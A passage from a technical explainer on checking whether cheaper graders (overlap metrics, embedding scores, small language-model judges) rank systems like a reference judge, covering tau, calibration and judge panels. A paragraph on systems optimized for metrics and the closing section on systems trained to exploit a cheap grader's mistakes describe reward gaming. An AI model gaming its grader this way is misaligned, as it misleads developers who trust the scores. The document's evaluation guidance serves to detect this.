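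With all 22 English–German systems, BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM. Without the two outliers, ESIM was clearly ahead, and YiSi-2's scores were unrelated to the human scores. Tau would have changed less, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores and the two outliers appear in only 41 of the 231 pairs. But in a set of six systems, one outlier appears in a third of the pairs, as F does in the running example.

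For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one poor system too high. Removing that system as an outlier raised their correlations but hid a real error, so it is safer to report correlations both with and without outliers.

Mathur and colleagues also compared metric scores with human ratings on 1,362 pairs of systems. BLEU improvements of one or two points, which published papers often report, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when the BLEU gap was three to five points, human ratings did not differ significantly in about a quarter of pairs.

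ROUGE has a similar problem with summaries. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by about half a ROUGE-1 point on a 100-point scale. They then used human ratings of 16 systems in one collection and 25 in another to test how well ROUGE-1 ordered systems whose scores were that close.

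| Pairs of systems included | Tau for ROUGE-1, 16 systems | Tau for ROUGE-1, 25 systems |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs within half a ROUGE-1 point | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Among the 16 systems, about 24 of the 120 pairs were within half a point of each other. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of those pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly, little better than chance. BERTScore did better on the same collection, but its tau fell from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

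Noise in the metrics explains little of the near-zero values. When Deutsch and colleagues computed each metric on all 11,490 test documents, instead of only the 100 with human ratings, the metrics' rankings became almost constant from one resample to another. The human rankings were less stable. Two of them from different samples of 100 documents would have a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85 with each other, so people may not have reliably separated some of the close pairs either. The near-zero values are therefore uncertain, but they don't support treating a half-point lead in ROUGE as an improvement.

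### Word overlap and language-model judges on the same translations

Recent WMT contests test both kinds of grader on the same systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the graders' scores with human ratings of about 20 systems for each of 14 language pairs. The table gives the average pairwise accuracy for some of the graders and the equivalent tau, assuming no ties.

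| Grader | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 0.849 | 0.70 |
| Claude 4 | judge | 0.839 | 0.68 |
| GEMBA-v2, using GPT-4.1 mini | judge | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding score | 0.795 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | judge | 0.794 | 0.59 |
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.783 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | embedding score | 0.772 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.767 | 0.53 |
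| COMET-22 | trained metric | 0.701 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | judge | 0.669 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | judge | 0.660 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | judge | 0.507 | 0.01 |

The best large judges ranked the systems more accurately than any overlap metric. With 20 systems, GPT-4.1 would put about 29 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order, and BLEU about 44. But BLEU and chrF were much more accurate than the judges with seven or eight billion parameters. A developer with good reference translations could have gotten a less accurate ranking by switching from chrF to a small judge.

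The comparison wasn't equal, because the overlap metrics had a professional translation to use as a reference and the judges in the table did not. References can also help judges. TASER, a grader built on OpenAI's o3, had a pairwise accuracy of 0.846 with references and 0.828 without them.

Some translation systems had also effectively optimized their output for automatic metrics, which reduced the accuracy of trained metrics more than that of word overlap. Lavie and colleagues accounted for this by recomputing the results on a selection of systems, using soft pairwise accuracy, a version of pairwise accuracy that also factors in how certain each grader's ranking of a pair is. COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. Part of word overlap's lead over trained metrics therefore came from the particular systems in the contest.

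Small judges can also do much better than they did in the 2025 contest. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge configurations on three language pairs from the 2023 contest, prompting each judge to find errors and rate their severity. Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 0.916, or a tau of about 0.83, and all 12 configurations fell between 0.904 and 0.944. The 2025 contest used a different prompt and a wider range of languages, including Bhojpuri and Icelandic, so the low results for small judges there may not be due to size alone.

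The newest results show a smaller gap between the best grader and character overlap. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives results for eight translation directions from the 2026 WMT contest. The best grader had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924, and chrF, the character-overlap score, had 0.890, compared with 0.849 and 0.789 a year earlier. The two years are hard to compare directly because the languages and systems changed. If soft pairwise accuracy is close to ordinary pairwise accuracy, as it was in 2025, the 2026 values correspond to taus of about 0.85 and 0.78.

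A grader that is better at ranking whole systems can be worse at item level. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore did, but all three were better than every large judge at comparing translations of the same passage. Lavie and colleagues called this surprising and noted that recent contests had shown the opposite. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, also found that language-model judges matched people's item-level preferences significantly better than a version of BLEU did, based on 24,000 human-rated translations in ten languages.

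All these contests use human ratings as the reference. chrF has a tau of 0.57 with human ratings and GPT-4.1 has a tau of 0.70, so their tau with each other could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.87.

### Embedding scores behave more like word overlap than like judges

An embedding score can recognize synonyms, so it might seem like a compromise between word overlap and a judge. Wang and colleagues tested this on three programming tasks, with 150 responses per task, by correlating different graders' scores response by response. The first two columns of figures below each give the highest Spearman's rho between any grader of one type and any word-overlap metric. The last three give Kendall's tau with human scores.

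| Task | Embedding scores and word overlap, rho | Prompted judges and word overlap, rho | Best word-overlap metric, tau | Best embedding score, tau | GPT-4o, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Writing code | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Summarizing code | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The embedding scores closely followed word overlap on the first two tasks, and less closely on the third. Their highest correlation with any other type of grader was only 0.38, 0.47 and 0.23 on the three tasks. Embedding and word-overlap metrics both compare the response with the same reference, so an unusual but correct solution can get lower scores from both. The best word-overlap metric also agreed with people's scores more closely than the best embedding score did, with a higher tau on all three tasks.

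These are item-level correlations, so they don't show how similarly the graders would rank whole systems. The responses came from twelve models, with an average of only 12 or 13 responses per model and task, too few for a reliable ranking. Mathur and colleagues provide some system-level evidence from translation. They compared five metrics, two of them based on embeddings. For each metric, more than half of its wrong decisions about pairs of systems were ones the other four also got wrong.

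Word-overlap metrics graded code summaries better than GPT-4o did, mostly because they penalized length. The task called for a brief description of what a piece of code does, but many models explained the code step by step. The reference summaries were short, so word-overlap metrics gave these long explanations low scores. GPT-4o gave one such explanation 5 out of 5, while people gave it 2.75.

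## Deciding whether to switch, and improving a grader that falls short

Before computing any tau, a developer should decide which result would justify a switch. A developer who decides afterwards can too easily settle on the coefficient, prompt format or set of systems that makes the cheaper grader look good enough.

The rule for switching depends on how the ranking will be used. To pick the best system, the candidate grader only has to put the right one first. To screen out weak systems, it has to keep the good ones above the cut-off, and the reference judge can then rank those that remain. A published ranking is the most demanding use, because readers may rely on the order of any two systems in it.

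### Where the 0.9 threshold comes from

Many studies treat two rankings as equivalent if their tau is at least 0.9, whatever the purpose of the comparison. This threshold comes from research on human assessors. Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* studied whether search systems keep their order when different people label the documents. Two extra assessors per query relabelled a sample of documents from two TREC collections. The assessors often disagreed about individual documents, but the rankings of systems stayed much the same. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, gives a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings based on different assessors' labels in its slide *Consistency*.

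Voorhees (2001) later concluded in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* that if rankings from equally qualified people typically have a tau just above 0.9, nobody can show that a method with a tau of 0.9 is worse than another assessor. The threshold was therefore a noise ceiling for one kind of evaluation. Even in that paper, the ceiling depended on the method, because results varied widely between assessors when each picked only the best page for a query.

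The ceiling for a newer collection is slightly lower. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's study in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, using a 2019 TREC collection with short passages, four grades of relevance and no description of what the searcher wanted. Their assessors agreed less on individual passages than Voorhees's did. Tau was 0.897, so on a strict reading of the threshold, these human assessors were not equivalent to one another.

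The convention is still in use. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns a choice or a score but writes no text. Its relevance labels matched those of human experts on 55% of query–document pairs in one legal collection and 65% in another. When these labels were used to rank 15 and 16 search systems, the rankings had taus of 0.90 to 0.93 with the experts' rankings. Fernandes and Pereira called them equivalent, citing Voorhees. Assuming no ties, Jev reversed four or five of the 105 or 120 pairs of systems in each ranking. Some of the top systems changed places when the score depended on how high each system put its first relevant document, which would matter to anyone choosing the best system.

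A fixed threshold works especially badly on small sets of systems. With 20 systems, a tau of 0.9 allows nine reversed pairs out of 190. With ten systems it allows two, and with six it allows none, since a single swap lowers tau to 0.867. In the running example, if the reference judge were compared with itself on separate sets of items, it would fail this test about a quarter of the time because of C and D. When systems vary widely in quality, the same threshold can be too lenient, as Sanderson and Soboroff warned.

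### A rule for small sets of systems

A better rule replaces the fixed threshold with the reference judge's own consistency. For a full ranking of a small set, a candidate grader passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It reverses no resolved pair, meaning a pair whose order under the reference judge holds up when the developer resamples items and reruns.
2. Its top system is also the reference judge's top system, or one that the reference judge cannot separate from it.
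3. Its tau is no lower than the bottom 5% of the taus between the reference judge's own rankings on resampled items.
4. Its tau is significant in the exact test or, if there are ties, in the permutation test.

The third condition catches a grader that reverses many unresolved pairs. Each reversal is excusable on its own, but many of them suggest that the grader is much noisier than the reference judge. With 20 or more systems, the first condition may be too strict, and a developer could allow a small number of reversals outside the top few places. How many to allow depends on how serious a wrong decision would be, which statistics can't determine.

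| Check | Small judge | Embedding score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved pairs reversed, of 14 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Top system (reference judge: A) | A | B | D |
| Tau-b (reference judge with itself: 0.87 or 1 in nearly all cases) | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| p-value | 0.017 | 0.136 | 0.86 |
| Full ranking | accept | reject | reject |
| Picking the best system | accept | reject | reject |
| Dropping the two weakest systems | accept | accept with care | reject |

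The small judge passes all four conditions, since the only pair it reverses, C and D, is unresolved.

Selecting the top system by embedding score would give B, which the reference judge scores three points below A. The embedding score would still be useful for screening, because it ranks E and F last, as the reference judge does. However, C leads E by only two standard errors under the embedding score, so with a different set of items C might be dropped instead of E. Screening with ROUGE-L would remove A, the best system, along with F, the worst.

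A pass on six systems is weak evidence about how the small judge will rank future systems, because a much less accurate grader could pass by luck. A developer who switches to the small judge therefore has reason to keep sending a sample of outputs to the reference judge, and that sample can also help correct the small judge's scores.

### Calibrating on a sample of reference scores

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a cheap judge to score every response and an expensive one to score a small random sample. They then fit a curve that predicts the expensive score from the cheap one. The curve may rise or stay level but never fall, so it cannot reverse the order of two individual responses. It can reverse the order of two systems' averages, because a ten-point difference in the cheap score may predict a large difference in the expensive score in one part of the scale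 and almost none in another. A second version also uses response length, which helps when the cheap judge overrates long answers.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 as the reference judge and GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap one. The five systems were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give unhelpful answers. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the sample, the calibrated scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly, a tau of about 0.97. This cost $4.05, about 14 times less than the $55 for grading everything with GPT-5.

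Calibration deserves only part of the credit. The table gives averages over all the sample sizes and label shares in the study.

| Scores from GPT-4.1 nano | Pairs in the right order | Right top system | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.82 |
| Calibrated on the score | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.84 |
| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement in pairwise accuracy came from including length. The set was also small, and four of its ten pairs were easy because they included the deliberately unhelpful system.

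The saving depends on what the developer compares it with. The $4.05 covers GPT-5 scores for only one of the five systems. Scoring 5% of every system's responses would bring the total to $6.25, a saving by a factor of 8.8. A developer could also spend the $4.05 on GPT-5 alone, which would pay for about 370 prompts per system. If the difference between two systems' scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the running example, 370 prompts give a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is enough to separate systems four points apart without a cheap judge, so calibration is worthwhile only if it beats this simpler option.

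Reusing one system's curve for the others assumes that the cheap judge errs the same way on all of them. Landesberg and Narayan check this by having the reference judge score 50 to 200 responses from each system and testing whether the average prediction error is zero. Three of the four systems passed. The unhelpful one failed because its predicted scores were 0.31 too high on a 0-to-1 scale, although it still ranked last. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini failed the check when it graded its own answers.

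The check detects large errors more easily than small ones. If the prediction error for a response has a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 100 responses has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A check of that size would probably detect an error large enough to reverse the order of A and D, which are nine points apart, but could easily miss one that reverses A and B.

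### How many reference labels calibration can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that seems to contradict the 14-fold saving. They consider methods that correct each system's score separately and without bias. The standard method averages the cheap scores *s̃* over *N* items, then adds the average difference from the reference score *s* on *n* other items that both have graded:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *s̃* + (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *s̃*)

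A refined version gives the cheap scores less weight when they are less informative. Even with unlimited cheap scores, using it is equivalent to having at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many reference labels, where ρ is the item-level correlation between the cheap scores and the reference labels. For pass/fail scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better.

They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own pass rate. Correction can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed. Under this condition, the judge makes at least as many errors as the system does, so its errors obscure the few failures of a strong system.

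The proof does not require the labels to be true, so a frontier judge's verdicts can take their place. The condition then compares two observable numbers: how often the cheap grader agrees with the reference judge, and how often the reference judge passes the system. Suppose the two graders agree on 92% of items and the errors fall equally in both directions:

| System's pass rate under the reference judge | Item-level correlation | Each reference label is worth at most | Does the factor-of-two limit apply? |
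|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 3.4 labels | no |
| 80% | 0.75 | 2.3 labels | no |
| 95% | 0.16 | 1.03 labels | yes |

The same cheap grader saves about 70% of the labels for a mediocre system and almost none for one that passes nearly every item. Harder items would therefore make the correction more useful.

The limit also assumes that the items the reference judge grades are a simple random sample. If the cheap judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for the standard method. If the reference judge gives scores from 0 to 100, the factor-of-two limit no longer follows, but the formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still describes what the standard method can achieve.

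In their experiments on a multiple-choice test and on MT-Bench, using pass/fail scores, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was often well below two, so a developer can't count on saving half.

Landesberg and Narayan achieve the 14-fold saving by reusing one system's labels for all five and by counting correctly ordered pairs. Reusing labels is cheaper, but it biases the scores of any system to which the curve does not transfer. Widely separated systems can still be ordered correctly when their scores are imprecise.

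### Sending close pairs to the reference judge

Another option is to let the cheap grader rank all the systems and use the reference judge only for the close pairs. This corrects errors caused by noise but not those caused by a consistent bias, which can put the wrong system ahead by a wide margin.

The running example shows both limits. Under the embedding score, the closest pairs are A–D, B–D and C–E, each 0.01 apart. Sending these pairs to the reference judge corrects the order of A and D and raises tau from 0.60 to 0.73. A and B stay reversed because the embedding score separates them by four standard errors, so that pair isn't sent. For the small judge, the closest pair is C and D. The reference judge would put C first, but it can't reliably separate them either, so the extra grading would do little to settle their order.

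The saving also depends on how the reference judge works. If it compares responses in pairs, it has to grade only three of the 15 pairs. If it scores responses one at a time, it has to grade five of the six systems, because those three pairs include every system but F.

To pick the best system, it is usually a better use of the same money to make a shortlist with the cheap grader and have the reference judge score only that. The embedding score's top three are B, D and A. Scoring only those three halves the cost of the reference judge, which would rank A first. ROUGE-L's top three would not include A, so the developer first needs evidence that the cheap grader reliably keeps the best systems on the shortlist.

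Some developers instead send individual items to the reference judge when the cheap judge has low confidence. This can distort the ranking if one system's responses are escalated more often and the reference judge is stricter or more lenient than the cheap one. Escalating the same randomly chosen items for every system avoids this problem.

### Repeated sampling and better settings

Averaging several verdicts from a small judge reduces the noise from their variation. It also makes a coarse scale finer, which breaks ties. But it doesn't reduce error from the choice of items or correct for the judge's consistent preferences.

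Repeated sampling often improves a ranking only slightly. In the running example, changes in the reference judge's verdicts account for 100 of the 484 points of variance in the difference between two systems. For a judge with the same noise, collecting five verdicts per response would reduce the standard error from 0.98 points to 0.90. Using the same number of calls on 2,500 different items would reduce it to 0.44, although the systems would have to respond to the new items too. Repeated sampling makes more sense when items are scarce or the judge's verdicts change a lot.

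Changing the judge's prompt and settings can correct errors that repeating its judgments cannot. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 configurations that combined seven open-weight models, four temperatures, 80 prompts, and showing the two responses in either one order or both. The prompts differed in their output format and in whether the judge first wrote its own answer, an explanation or its confidence.

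To save money, they tested every configuration on a ninth of the human-labelled comparisons, the best third on a third of the comparisons, and the best ninth on all of them. This took a third as many verdicts as testing every configuration on every comparison. The search cost about $2,000, and they estimate that testing as many judges by the methods of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard would have cost about $2 million. The best configurations outperformed earlier judges and used only open-weight models.

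Most of the saving came from using item-level agreement with people instead of a rank correlation. With 6,500 verdicts per judge, models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, so rank correlation could not separate them. Their agreement rates were 48% and 50%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points.

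Item-level agreement is a sensible way to narrow down thousands of configurations, but it doesn't show whether a grader's errors favour particular systems. A developer can use it to find a handful of good configurations, then compare their rankings of the systems with the reference judge's on fresh items. Tuning also has to start from a capable enough model. With one default prompt, Qwen2.5 judges with fewer than seven billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer response.

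### Rotating several judges

Adding items does not remove a judge's preferences for particular systems. Averaging several judges' verdicts reduces the effect of preferences they do not share, but having every judge grade every response multiplies the cost. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) instead rotates the judges so that each response gets one verdict and each judge grades an equal share of every system's responses. Differences between judges in their average leniency towards a system then cancel out.

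They tested this on the 80 questions of MT-Bench with five models, from Qwen 2.5 7B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as both systems and judges. The table compares four ways of spending five judge calls per question and system. The reference is the ranking produced when all five judges grade all the responses.

| Use of the five calls | Tau-b with the full panel | Different top system |
|---|---|---|
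| One judge grades five responses | 0.66 | 51% |
| A random judge grades each of five responses | 0.92 | 33% |
| All five judges grade one response | 0.94 | 27% |
| Five judges take turns on five responses | 0.96 | 20% |

Using more than one judge brings the largest gain, and rotation adds a little more. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, a single judge already had a tau of 0.91, and all three ways of using several judges reached about 0.99.

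These figures measure only how well a few calls reproduce the panel's ranking. The panel could still be wrong or disagree with a separate frontier judge, so a panel of cheap judges needs its own test against the reference judge, like any other candidate grader. Rotation is also no cheaper than a single judge if the panel includes expensive models.

Zhu and colleagues note that rotation does not remove bias shared by the whole panel, and judges often share errors. Correlated errors also limit how much adding judges helps. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, then *k* equally good judges are equivalent to only *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two.

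Judges also differ in quality, so equal votes may not be the best way to combine them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge *k* a sensitivity γ<sub>k</sub>. The probability that the judge prefers system *i* to system *j* becomes

1/(1 + e<sup>−γ<sub>k</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

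A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, and its verdicts hardly affect the ranking. In simulations where judges had different values of γ, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. The extended model's intervals contained the true strengths close to 95% of the time.

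Because the method uses no human labels, it measures sensitivity relative to the ranking that the judges jointly produce. A judge that is right where the others share a mistake may therefore be given less weight. Requiring two judges to agree has a similar limit, as Han and Kim's results showed.

### What to report and when to test again

A short table of every system's score under both graders lets readers recompute tau and check any pair. Alongside it, a developer should report:

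- the acceptance rule, and whether it was set before the results were known
- how many systems and items the test included, and how the developer chose them
- the exact version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting of each judge, and the aggregation method
- tau-b, the number of reversed and tied pairs, and the exact or permutation p-value
- a confidence interval, and whether it comes from resampling items, systems or both
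- the noise ceiling, and how many reruns it is based on
- each resolved pair that the candidate reverses, with the gap under both graders
- whether the top system stayed the same
- how many graders and configurations the developer tried, including those that failed
- the cost of both graders, including any reference labels used for calibration

A new version of either judge needs another test, even if its name barely changes, as with the two Sonnet versions in Ayyagari's study. If the developer has saved the systems' outputs, the new version can grade those without the systems having to run again. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend periodically checking fresh batches of reference scores, in case the relation between the two judges has drifted.

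A new system needs a check if it differs from those in the original test, for example because it comes from another developer, writes longer answers or is much stronger. Scoring 50 to 200 of its responses with the reference judge can reveal a large bias in the cheaper grader towards or against it. If the system ranks near the top, the reference judge should compare it directly with the leaders.

The switch is riskiest when developers have trained or selected a system with the candidate grader, because the system's outputs may exploit that grader's mistakes. Parry and colleagues found signs of a similar problem with fixed human labels. When new assessors relabelled the 2019 collection, some modern search systems fell substantially in the ranking, especially those built on closed language models or trained to imitate them. Years of development against the same labels may have fitted these systems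 to one group of assessors' opinions. The leading systems also scored 0.78 to 0.80 on the original labels. Parry and colleagues estimate a ceiling of roughly 0.81 from human assessors' own rankings, so the original labels could no longer separate the best systems from people.

A developer who trains a system against a cheap grader should keep the reference judge out of training and use it to compare the system before and after training. If the system's score improves a lot under the cheap grader but little or not at all under the reference judge, the earlier tau no longer applies to that system.
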